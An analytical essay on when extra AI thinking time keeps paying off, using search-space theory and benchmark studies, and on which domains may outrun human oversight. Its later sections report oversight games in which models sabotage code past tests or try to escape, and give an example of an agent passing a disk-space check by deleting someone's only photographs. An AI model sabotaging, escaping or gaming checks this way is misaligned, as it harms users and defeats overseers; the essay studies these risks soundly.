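In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what much more capable AI could achieve. It lists five things that would limit such a system however well it thought.

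| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals take time to grow and respond |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories and few particle accelerators to test them |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead |
| Constraints from people | Clinical trials must follow the law, and people are slow to change habits |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

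Amodei expects the limits to matter most at first, because a capable AI would find ways around many of them, such as faster laboratory methods. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. This forecast is optimistic, but it still assumes steeply diminishing returns to thinking, because millions of AI copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, would speed up progress only tenfold.

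One way around slow experiments is to predict their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. On their measure, assuming the score won't change gives an error of 0.61, and random variation between identical runs keeps the error from falling below about 0.21. Models have closed half of that gap. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030. But each of these experiments followed at least two similar ones with known scores. Prediction is probably harder for experiments unlike any tried before, and those are the ones for which a reliable prediction would save the most.

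Another way is to run experiments in parallel. Suppose a biologist wants to find the highest of 1,024 doses that a cell culture can survive, and each experiment takes a week. Testing one dose at a time and halving the range takes ten weeks. Testing 31 doses at once divides the range into 32 parts, so two weeks are enough, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. The parallel search is five times as fast, but it needs 31 times the equipment and 62 experiments instead of ten, because the biologist must choose all the doses in a batch before seeing any of its results. More thinking can improve the design of each batch, but the equipment and experiments still cost money.

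A model could also learn more from each trial. Epoch AI tests this with *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game that a model plays ten times while keeping notes. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that the evidence, though patchy, suggested AI could not get better at a game this way. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro learned little from their own play. Even an experienced player's full advice helped them achieve only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives, while an expert achieves about 20. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models, Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models, are the first to improve substantially over ten games. However, most people get far fewer than ten chances to plan a career or a war.

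AI companies already combine all three approaches, and people still choose much of the research. A METR report on Anthropic, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably explains most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

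AI research is also a favourable case because its experiments are computer programs. Many finish within hours, and a company can run more of them by buying more chips. By contrast, a trial of a drug to prevent dementia has to follow people for years, no matter what computer designed the drug.

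## How the structure of a search space predicts a plateau

Slow feedback limits a dementia trial, but it can't explain every plateau. Some reasoning models of early 2025 could find a meeting time that met a long list of constraints, yet struggled to find the shortest route through a dozen cities. Neither task requires waiting for outside feedback. The difference may come from the search space, which consists of all candidate solutions, the quality of each, and the steps that lead from one to another.

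A search space can be pictured as a landscape in which each point is a candidate solution and its height is the solution's quality. Neighbouring points differ by one step, such as changing a line in a program or swapping two cities in a route. A searcher moves from point to point and learns the height of each. Nearly every step helps if the ground slopes steadily up to the best solution, but most steps achieve nothing if it is flat or broken.

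### A lock with 40 switches

Suppose a lock has 40 switches, each up or down, and opens only when all of them are in the right position. The switches have 2⁴⁰ possible settings, or about 1.1 trillion. If the lock gives no feedback until it opens, every wrong setting looks the same, and a thief may need about a trillion tries.

Suppose the switches are instead in eight blocks of five, and a light comes on when a whole block is right. Each block has 2⁵ = 32 settings, so the thief needs at most 8 × 32 = 256 tries. If every switch has its own light, the thief needs at most two tries per switch, or 80 in total. All three locks have the same number of settings and one right answer, so the size of a search space is little help in predicting the number of tries unless we also know what the thief can learn from a wrong one.

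The graph for the lock without lights is also misleading. After a billion tries, the chance of having opened it is 0.09%. After 100 billion it is 9%, and after a trillion it is 91%. With tries on a logarithmic axis, the curve stays close to zero for almost eleven tenfold increases, then rises 82 points in the twelfth. A tester who stopped at a billion tries would report a plateau at zero, although the chance eventually reaches 100%.

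Unreliable lights are much better than none. If each reading of a light has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the thief can read each light nine times and trust the majority. This takes 360 readings and gets all 40 switches right 96% of the time. But rereading doesn't help if a light repeats the same error, as many checkers do.

### Rugged and misleading landscapes

When every switch has its own light, the thief can set each one independently, but in most real problems the parts interact. The NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues introduced in the late 1980s to study evolution, lets researchers adjust how much the parts interact. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (Chen and Tang, 2025) describes the model as a row of N genes with two variants each, which can stand for switches. Each switch contributes a random amount that depends on its own position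 and the positions of K other switches, and the height of a setting is the sum of these contributions.

If K is 0, the landscape has one peak, and a climber who accepts only improvements always reaches it. If K is N − 1, changing one switch changes every contribution, so the heights of neighbouring settings are unrelated. A setting is then a peak if it is higher than all N of its neighbours, which has probability 1/(N + 1). With 40 switches, there are on average 2⁴⁰/41 peaks, or about 27 billion, and the climber stops at the first one they reach.

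Chen and Tang studied very large landscapes in which K is a fixed proportion of N. They proved that the greatest height per switch approaches the same value whatever that proportion is. Raising the proportion therefore makes the summit harder to find but does not lower it, so a search can plateau well below it. These landscapes also have exponentially many nearly optimal settings that differ from one another in about half their switches. Close to the maximum, no series of small changes leads from one to another without a descent.

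Restarting from new points can help when a search space has many peaks. Chen and Tang cite a laboratory experiment on evolution that found 514 peaks, 74 of them high. If climbs ended equally often at every peak, one climb would reach a high peak 14% of the time, and at least one of ten climbs would do so 79% of the time.

In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured similar landscapes for language models that write algorithms. They studied six models on six design tasks and found many separate peaks. Good algorithms lay in dense clusters when the task was to design heuristics, or rules of thumb for hard problems, but were few and scattered when it was to find formulas that fit data. The landscape also differed between models, because a model's proposals determine which solutions lie one step apart.

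A search space is deceptive when local improvements lead away from the best solution. For example, a robot rewarded for getting closer to a maze's exit can get stuck in a dead end beside it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested a method that ignored the goal and rewarded only behaviour unlike anything tried before. In maze navigation and two-legged walking, this method did significantly better than a search that pursued the goal directly.

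A small change makes the 40-switch lock deceptive. Suppose each block of five switches scores a point for every switch that is down, but six points if all five are up. The best total is 48. From most settings of a block, every improvement turns another switch down, so the climb ends at five points. A climber who always takes the biggest improvement reaches six only in blocks that start with at least four switches up, which are 6 of the 32 possible settings. Starting from random settings, it gets all eight blocks right about once in 650,000 climbs. A searcher who knows where the blocks begin and end can still solve the lock in 256 tries by testing all 32 settings of each block. Being able to split a problem into parts can therefore make up for a misleading score.

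### Hardness thresholds

Two problems can look alike but be very different to search. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) used a puzzle about ordering food in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* Each guest has three preferences, such as "nachos", "ratatouille" or "no pie", and is satisfied if the order meets at least one. The question is whether any order satisfies everyone. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT.

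When the preferences are random, the difficulty depends on the ratio of guests to dishes. Many orders work if there are few guests per dish, while contradictions soon appear if there are very many. At a ratio of about 4.27, half the puzzles have a solution, and specialised programs take far longer than they do at lower or higher ratios.

Each guest rules out one order in eight. With 50 dishes and 100 guests, on average one order in 630,000 works. With 213 guests, close to the threshold, one in 2.2 trillion does. Roughly doubling the length of the problem's description makes working orders millions of times rarer.

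If each guest has only two preferences, the problem becomes 2-SAT, which has fast methods at any size. If one preference fails, the other must be met, so each choice forces a chain of others and a contradiction shows up quickly. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested models on 2-SAT and 3-SAT using pairs of formulas, one solvable and one not, that differed by a single small edit. A model succeeded only if it classified both formulas correctly, so random guessing would get 25%. On 3-SAT, GPT-5 succeeded on 79% of pairs with 25 variables and 35% with 50, though the second figure is rough because only about a fifth of the runs at 50 variables finished. On 2-SAT, it still performed well with 50 variables. Because the format was the same, this is good evidence that structure affects accuracy, but the study didn't vary thinking time.

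### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

The no-free-lunch theorems state that all search algorithms perform equally well on average under a uniform distribution over problems, as *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains. Under this distribution, every possible arrangement of heights is equally likely, so a search method has no structure to exploit and can't use the heights it has already seen to predict the rest. Climbing, wandering at random and deliberately descending all do equally well on average, provided no method visits a point twice.

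This doesn't make the methods equal in practice, because real problems aren't a uniform sample of all possible ones. The 2020 paper adds that the theorems don't imply that we should assume they are, and *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* concludes that we can't expect the conditions for equal performance to hold. The theorems also don't make longer thinking useless. Even on the lock without lights, ten times as many tries give ten times the chance of success, until that chance nears 100%.

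The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no model can search better than chance on every kind of problem. A model beats chance only when its search habits, many of which come from training, fit the structure of the problem.

### Five predictors

Longer thinking should keep helping when partial progress is visible, as it is on the lock with lights. It should also help when the parts of a problem can be solved separately, because the search times for the parts then add up instead of multiplying, and when errors can be undone, because a wrong turn then wastes only the time spent on it. The needed information also has to be present, since without it the searcher can't tell how good a candidate solution is, however long it thinks.

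Finally, the model must already have some chance of success, or there will be nothing to select or build on. Short attempts can make that chance look like zero when it isn't. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) separates finding a strategy from completing the proof. Suppose a proof takes 30,000 tokens to write out once the model has the right idea. Attempts of 10,000 tokens never succeed, so someone who treats each further 10,000 tokens as a fresh try with the same chance would predict that extra thinking won't help. But a single attempt of 40,000 tokens might succeed easily, because the model can keep building on its idea instead of starting again.

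### Tests across tasks

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen et al., 2025), a Microsoft Research study, compared five reasoning models and four conventional ones on eight tasks. Newer models have long since overtaken all nine. The tasks included 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Anyone can check a proposed 3-SAT solution quickly, but proving that a route is the shortest is as hard as finding it.

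| Model | 3-SAT | Shortest route |
|---|---:|---:|
| o3-mini | 96.1% | 56.4% |
| o1 | 88.9% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.3% | 46.7% |

Easier checking may explain the difference, as Balachandran and colleagues suggest, but the two search spaces also differ in size. The largest 3-SAT problems had 15 variables and 32,768 possible settings, while 13 cities allow about 240 million different routes.

A second experiment varied the amount of computation directly. GPT-4o, a conventional model, made up to 256 attempts at each route problem, and a perfect checker picked out any correct answer. Accuracy rose from 42% to 95% on problems with few cities but barely moved on those with many. Checking can't explain the lack of improvement, because the experimenters had already computed the right answers. If GPT-4o had a 1% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 256 attempts would be correct 92%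 of the time, so its chance on most of the hard problems must have been far lower. This supports the last of the five predictors.

On meeting scheduling, the reasoning models used more and more tokens as the constraints tightened, and they mostly kept their accuracy. On the route problems, their token use stopped growing beyond about 11 cities, while their accuracy fell quickly. A model can check which constraints a proposed meeting time fails, but it can't tell from a route alone how much longer that route is than the shortest one. These results fit the first predictor, but scheduling and route problems differ in many other ways.

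The same study found that reasoning models scored over 25 points higher on graduate-level physics questions than on chemistry and biology, although they spent more tokens on chemistry. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that physics needs more calculation and the other subjects more knowledge. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for images, where extra computation helped with reasoning but could hurt on tasks that required only perception. We would expect both results if thinking can't supply missing information.

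Long texts offer a more controlled test. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) hid a short sequence of words in about 128,000 tokens of text. They asked models for either one sequence that met the conditions or all of them. Only one existed, so the right answer was the same, but finding all of them required ruling out every alternative. Most models were much less accurate when asked for all of them, though Claude Opus 4.6 improved. Jain and Velingker also enlarged the search space without lengthening the text, by using shorter words.

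### Size, attempts and chance of success

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, varied only the size of a problem. They gave five models from one DeepSeek family four simple tasks, such as adding up to 500 numbers. The chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially with the number of items, n, according to

p(n) = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν),

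where "start" is the chance for a problem of size zero, "floor" is the chance for extremely large ones, and ν measures how large a problem the model can handle. For addition, ν was 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. With a start of 100% and a floor of zero, this is the error formula for a long plan: the small model slips on 3.7% of the numbers and the large one on 0.27%, and neither notices.

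If the large model's curve continued to sums of 3,640 numbers, the model would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. If it could split the sum into ten parts of 364 numbers and check each part, it could keep the parts it got right and redo only the others, as with the lock. It would then need about 27 short sums on average, which is less work than three full attempts.

These experiments didn't vary thinking time, and all the AI models came from one old family. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses a similar exponential model for mathematical programming puzzles but warns against taking it literally, because solving a puzzle often depends on one good insight rather than a long, error-free derivation.

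*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) varied the thinking level on questions about diagrams with numerical answers. For each setting, it estimated the size of answer that the model got right half the time. With ten times as many tokens, that size grew by a factor of about 1,700 (margin of error roughly 130 to 25,000), or about three more digits. Whether such a curve looks steep or shallow depends on how the tester measures size.

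*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared problems by how often a model solved them with ordinary reasoning, then gave the model 15 to 20 times as much computation.

| Difficulty | Starting accuracy | Gain (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 94.4% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Medium | 53.0% | 8.5 | 18% |
| Hard | 8.4% | 9.0 | 10% |

Accuracy rose by the most points on hard problems, but the share of failures eliminated was largest on easy ones. Starting accuracy on the hard group was 8.4%, so at least some of those problems already had some chance of being solved, and the gain there doesn't contradict the result on the hardest routes.

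*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an older study of a much wider range of tasks, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers in which a model either answered at once or first wrote out its reasoning. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. In the study's own experiments on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

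Sprague and colleagues found that written reasoning helped mainly with carrying out a plan, such as doing the arithmetic, and that giving the plan to a conventional solver worked even better. Their comparisons used short reasoning by models from before o1, so the results don't show where a long search levels off.

### Which predictors have been measured

Most of these studies compare whole tasks, which differ in several features at once. Some results from earlier sections come closer to testing one predictor alone.

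| Predictor | Closest measurement | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Partial progress is visible | Hiding the scores on four AI research tasks cut two models' ratings by half or more | Weak, because chance could explain the drop |
| Parts can be solved separately | A system that settled every move separately solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi | One system, with several changes made together |
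| Errors can be undone | No experiment that varies only this | Argued |
| Needed information is present | Daily news raised GPT 5.5's forecasting accuracy from 17.9% to 24.8% | Measured for accuracy, but not for the return on thinking |
| The model has some chance of success | GPT-4o's repeated attempts at easy and hard routes | Measured directly, on one old model |

The lock arithmetic proves that the first two features can matter enormously, but not how much they matter for language models on real work. A model may miss an obvious signal, or find a way to split a problem that looked indivisible. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when it produces varied, relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to judge them. That describes the published results well, but it comes from summarizing many methods, not from a controlled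 test.

### Training as a rival explanation

Mathematics and code have most of the favourable features, but developers have also trained models most heavily on problems with checkable answers in these areas. Perhaps long thinking works there because of that training. If so, training on another field could move its plateau, whereas a plateau caused by the structure of the problem would remain.

Several results support this explanation. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as its conventional V3, and Hazra and colleagues gave both models the same 3-SAT puzzles, so the search landscape was the same for both. Near the threshold, the accuracy of V3 and the other conventional models fell to about 10%, while R1 was more accurate there than the conventional models were on easy puzzles. But R1 also thought for much longer, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from its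 training and how much from the extra thinking. The puzzles also had at most ten variables, so R1 could have tried every possible setting, of which there were at most 1,024.

Balachandran and colleagues found a similar gap on small mazes. These have clear rules and paths that are easy to follow, yet only o1 and o3-mini reached 80%. DeepSeek R1 did worse than Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model, so clear structure was not enough for every reasoning model to benefit. Llama 3.1 scored 40% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but 1% on the 2025 exam, which appeared after its release, while the reasoning models fell by 7 to 30 points. The new exam has only 30 questions and may have been harder, but the drops suggest that familiarity with the older problems raised the scores on them.

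*Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It analyses a simple task, linear regression from examples, and shows that extra thinking can lower performance if the training data doesn't sufficiently cover the skills the task requires. Experiments on larger networks showed the same effect.

Training is unlikely to fully explain why the gains from extra thinking are concentrated in mathematics and symbolic tasks. Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in comparisons that predate large-scale training of reasoning models. Those earlier models had been trained on plenty of worked mathematics, though, so this evidence mainly counts against reinforcement learning as the only cause. Structure and training are also connected, because a reliable check makes a problem easier both to search and to train on. Structure may have determined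 what developers trained models to do, and that training may then have produced much of the gain.

### An experiment that would separate them

Balachandran and colleagues point out that isolating the effects of training requires access to the same model before and after each stage. A clean experiment would also need to vary the structure of the search space without changing the subject, which the NK model makes possible.

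Researchers could build puzzles with 20 switches and a display that shows the total score. A program can find the best setting by trying all 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. Each switch would interact with one other switch in the smooth puzzles and with ten others in the rugged ones, but the instructions and display would be identical. Because even a rugged puzzle gives a score after every try, researchers could train models on both kinds, which would be difficult with a lock that gives no signal.

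Researchers would then train three copies of one model with equal computation, the first on smooth puzzles, the second on rugged ones and the third on something unrelated. Each copy would attempt new puzzles of both kinds with budgets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens, and the number of tries allowed would grow in proportion to the budget. The researchers would compare how much each copy improves with more thinking time.

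| Copy of the model | If structure explains the return | If training explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on smooth puzzles | Steeper on smooth puzzles | Steeper on smooth puzzles |
| Trained on rugged puzzles | Steeper on smooth puzzles | Steeper on rugged puzzles |
| Trained on something unrelated | Steeper on smooth puzzles | Little return on either |

The second and third rows distinguish the explanations. A mixed result is likely, and the sizes of the differences would then show how much each factor contributes. With 200 puzzles for each combination, the full test would use at most about 1.3 billion tokens, which a research group could afford on a small open model.

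No published study seems to have done this. The design's main weakness is that any language model's training data already includes descriptions of hill climbing and trial and error, so even the untrained copy would start with a bias toward methods that suit smooth puzzles. Training small networks from scratch, as Jones did with Hex, would remove that bias, but the results might not apply to large language models.

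## Which domains may first outrun human oversight

Extra thinking time helps AI most on problems where progress is visible and checks are reliable, so AI may far outperform people on those problems first. Whether that puts a domain beyond human oversight depends on whether the phrase means that AI outperforms people, that people can't follow its reasons, that they can't check its results, or that they can't correct it in time.

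A system can outperform people, produce work they can't check, or act too fast for them to stop, and any one of these can be true without the others. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division, but anyone can check its answer. A trading program may follow rules its owner understands and still lose a great deal of money before the owner can stop it.

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested the simplest version, in which people worked with an unreliable chatbot. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they had without it. Imperfect help can therefore be useful, though that chatbot was far weaker than today's models.

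| Domain | Does AI outperform people? | Can people follow its reasons? | Can they check its results? | Can they correct it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, on many open problems | Not always | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Usually, since few proofs are urgent |
| Cybersecurity | Fast and cheap on test networks, but not compared with the best human attackers | In principle, but the records are very long | A break-in is easy to confirm, but security isn't | Doubtful, and untested against active defenders |
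| Persuasion | Yes, in text | They can read the messages, but not see why they work | Only on average, in controlled trials | Opinions mostly drift back, but a vote stands |
| AI research | On tasks with a score, but not in choosing questions | Mostly | Where there is a score | Unclear if the work stays inside a company |

Mathematics has gone furthest in the first two senses. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) expects people to remember that proof as the moment AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. But mathematics is also the domain where people can best check results and have the most time to respond.

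People are more likely to react too late in cybersecurity. The fastest successful attack on AISI's hardest network took just over five hours, so a company that reviewed its logs once a day might not notice it until it was over. The median run used enough tokens to fill about 110,000 pages, although much of that was probably earlier text that the model processed again.

### The argument from checking

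There is a reassuring argument about what happens as thinking time grows:

1. Thinking time pays most where people or programs can check the answers.
2. AI will therefore exceed people first in those domains.
3. People will therefore still be able to check its outputs, even when they don't understand its reasoning.

The evidence for the starting point is good, but training may explain part of it. Larger thinking budgets helped much more on FrontierMath than on HealthBench, but developers have trained models most heavily on mathematics and code. Higher effort also improved forecasting, even though nobody can check a forecast when the model makes it.

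AI can overtake human experts even in domains where nobody has shown that longer thinking helps. It has already overtaken expert persuaders, evidently through speed and volume, without any evidence that thinking time was the cause. Still, extra thinking will probably widen AI's lead most in domains with good ways to check answers.

Whether the outputs then stay checkable is easiest to test in mathematics, where people already have to deal with proofs that no person wrote.

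### How mathematicians handle AI proofs

The Riemann proof has 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Levent Alpöge released no paper to explain the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version is about 60,000 pages long and that the announcement's figure of 250,000 was a joke. Reading 60,000 pages at 20 pages a day would take one person more than eight years.

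Checking the proof was much faster. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Using several checkers matters because Lean itself has had a bug that could make it accept an invalid proof.

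Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled on the day of the announcement. Two independently written checkers accepted the full proof that day, one of them in under half an hour. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company behind the proof. This isn't worrying, because many other people repeated the work and a proof checker gives the same result whoever runs it.

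The weakest point of a proof checked in Lean is usually the statement being proved. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

An expert can spot that mistake, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. One formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, relies on about 5,600. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. Xena also reports that OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who sees a Lean file beside a paper could easily assume it does.

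Mathematicians disagree about how much they gain from this kind of checking. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the proof himself. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and learn from. Their objection is about understanding and gives no reason to doubt the hypothesis. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on this lack of understanding: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

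People can still come to understand a proof after an AI produces it. When OpenAI released its proof of a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis in October, number theorists began working through it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof combined well-known ideas in a surprising way and needed no new concepts. Some of its techniques came from the mathematicians who were studying it. For Claude's partial result in August, two Anthropic mathematicians examined the argument while Claude and another employee formalized it in Lean. Claude had recommended that a human number theorist validate the work.

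Terence Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for finding a proof first and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding better proofs of them. This may work well for a proof that combines familiar ideas, but nobody knows how long it would take to digest a 60,000-page proof.

### What a correct answer leaves open

A correct answer can still be dangerous. In cybersecurity, confirming that a method of breaking into a system works only makes it more useful to an attacker. A mathematical result could also help attackers if it revealed a fast way to break a widely used form of encryption.

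Like a software test, a check also covers only what somebody thought to specify. If an agent is told to free up disk space, a program can measure exactly how much it freed, but the agent can pass by deleting the only copy of someone's photographs.

Oversight also depends on who can run the check. Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean and asked Xena's author to look at it. The author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Outsiders with the code could rent a similar machine, so this obstacle is mostly financial.

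A bigger problem is evidence that could be checked but that companies keep from the public, such as the material Anthropic removed from METR's public assessment. A chatbot company could likewise measure which messages persuade its users, and outsiders couldn't repeat the test.

### Whether skill carries over

The reassuring argument also holds only if AI's advantage stays in domains where its work can be reliably checked. If practice on proofs and programs also makes a model better at strategy or research judgement, AI could exceed people in work that nobody can reliably check.

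*A Bear Case*, an essay from early 2025, predicts that AI won't outrun human oversight to any great extent. It expects training by reward to produce tools that are reliable for particular tasks and environments but fail outside them. Longer reasoning might bring some benefit elsewhere, but only a fixed amount. The essay also doubts that reasoning for millions of tokens would solve mathematics, but concedes that if mathematics were solved, its other predictions might not hold.

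Mathematics isn't completely solved, but the essay's doubt about it looks much weaker now. So does its claim that software agents break down once a codebase becomes complex, since Claude Opus 4.6 has written a 100,000-line compiler. But programs can check much of the work in both fields, so neither result settles whether this progress will transfer to work that is harder to check.

Also in 2025, the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton, in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, described a world in which AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs. Hilton defines a vastly superhuman AI as one that could solve within a couple of hours any problem that a human mathematician could solve in about ten years.

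Hilton starts with games, where cheap automatic feedback let researchers build superhuman systems with relatively little effort. Mathematics offers similar feedback, as long as AI can generate enough new problems and translate informal arguments into formal ones. Jobs with vague goals and slow results need expensive real-world data, which could delay progress by two to five years or more. Hilton deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, and a commenter objected that this omission may largely determine the forecast.

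Hilton expects some mathematical skill to carry over to other fields and thinks this may already be happening. But advanced mathematics depends increasingly on specialist intuition, which seems to transfer poorly even in people. Another argument in the comments, however, is that if a model reaches superhuman mathematics by learning to judge informal proofs, that judgement might also help in software and AI research. The success of Aletheia, whose checker reads ordinary prose, makes this route more plausible.

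The measurements don't settle the matter. Forecasting takes judgement under uncertainty, and the best bots now do it about as well as professionals. But developers can score forecasts once the events have happened, so the bots may have learned that skill directly. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on research tasks with a score than on open-ended questions, and extra thinking hardly helped Qwen3.5 models with general principles of teaching.

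None of these results isolates the effect of training on proofs and programs on other skills, because developers train models on much else too. A better test would be to train one copy of a model further on proofs alone, then have experts compare its research plans with the original's without knowing which model wrote which. Until someone does this, it would be risky to assume superhuman ability will be limited to domains with good checks.

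### Weaker overseers

When answers can't be checked exactly, people or weaker models must judge stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which one model oversees and another tries to defeat the oversight. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role and compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

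| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of more capable models | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden killer | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | Judges improved, debaters didn't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program that passes its tests | Both sides improved, saboteurs faster | 10.0% |
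| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseers improved, escaping AIs hardly did | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed in Debate would be right half the time, so the 51.7% success rate there is barely better than chance and doesn't make Debate a real exception. Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight succeeds even less often as the capability gap between the overseer and the AI grows.

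These percentages come from fitted curves, not from counting games at that exact gap. They also allow for oversight in several stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every stage has to succeed. If models are equally good at both roles, the Elo formula gives a single stage across 400 points a 9% chance of success. Two stages of 200 points have a 24% chance each, or 6% together. If the game instead gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, one stage succeeds 50% of the time and two stages 58%. Adding a stage therefore helps only in the second case, where the game favours the overseer.

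Backdoor Code is the most relevant game for work that looks checkable, because the sabotaged program has to pass the original tests. More capable saboteurs did better mainly because more of their sabotage worked, rather than because they hid it better. This result is mildly encouraging, but the sabotage was often obvious to people and much simpler than a real attack.

The games have other limits. The models are old, and they misbehaved because the prompt told them to. Engels and colleagues varied the models' capability but not their thinking time, so the results don't show whether a weaker overseer could catch up by thinking longer.

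### Budgets in safety tests

Safety testers may conclude that a model can't do something dangerous only because they didn't spend enough. If each $10 attempt at a harmful task succeeds once in a thousand times, a $1,000 test will probably produce no successes, while someone who spends $50,000 will almost certainly get at least one. This assumes that the person can recognise a success, which is usually easy in hacking.

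A test with a small budget can understate a model's ability even more when a task needs one long attempt, because short runs would fail no matter how many the model gets. According to McFadyen and colleagues, tests with fixed budgets increasingly understate what models can do, because newer models make better use of large budgets. A low-budget test can therefore also hide progress from one model to the next.

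Tillman expects compute extrapolation to make it much harder to test models for dangerous abilities. Testers can no longer assume that a model stops improving beyond the longest thinking time used in training, so they have no obvious limit on how much thinking time to test.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish performance as a curve over spending, state the rules they used and compare models over the same wide range of budgets. The upper end of the curve shows what a rich user could obtain, and the lower end what someone with little money could. The team deliberately kept its own methods simple, so it describes its results as a lower bound. Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark already allows very large budgets.

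The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to account for thinking time when they assess risk, but how much they should test remains an open question. If results are still improving at the largest thinking budget a developer can afford to test, it is safest to treat them as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Ord's governance analysis

The same problem affects laws that classify models by how much computation went into training them. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, Ord (2025) argues that the effect of using more computation for thinking on these laws depends on whether developers use it to serve customers or to train better models.

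If most of the extra computation goes to serving customers, some of the effects are reassuring. When a model needs 100 times as much computation per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so a new model changes the world more slowly. The first AI to match people at a job might cost more than their wages, which would give governments and safety researchers time to study it. Stealing a model would also save less money, because the thief would still have to pay for the computation to run it.

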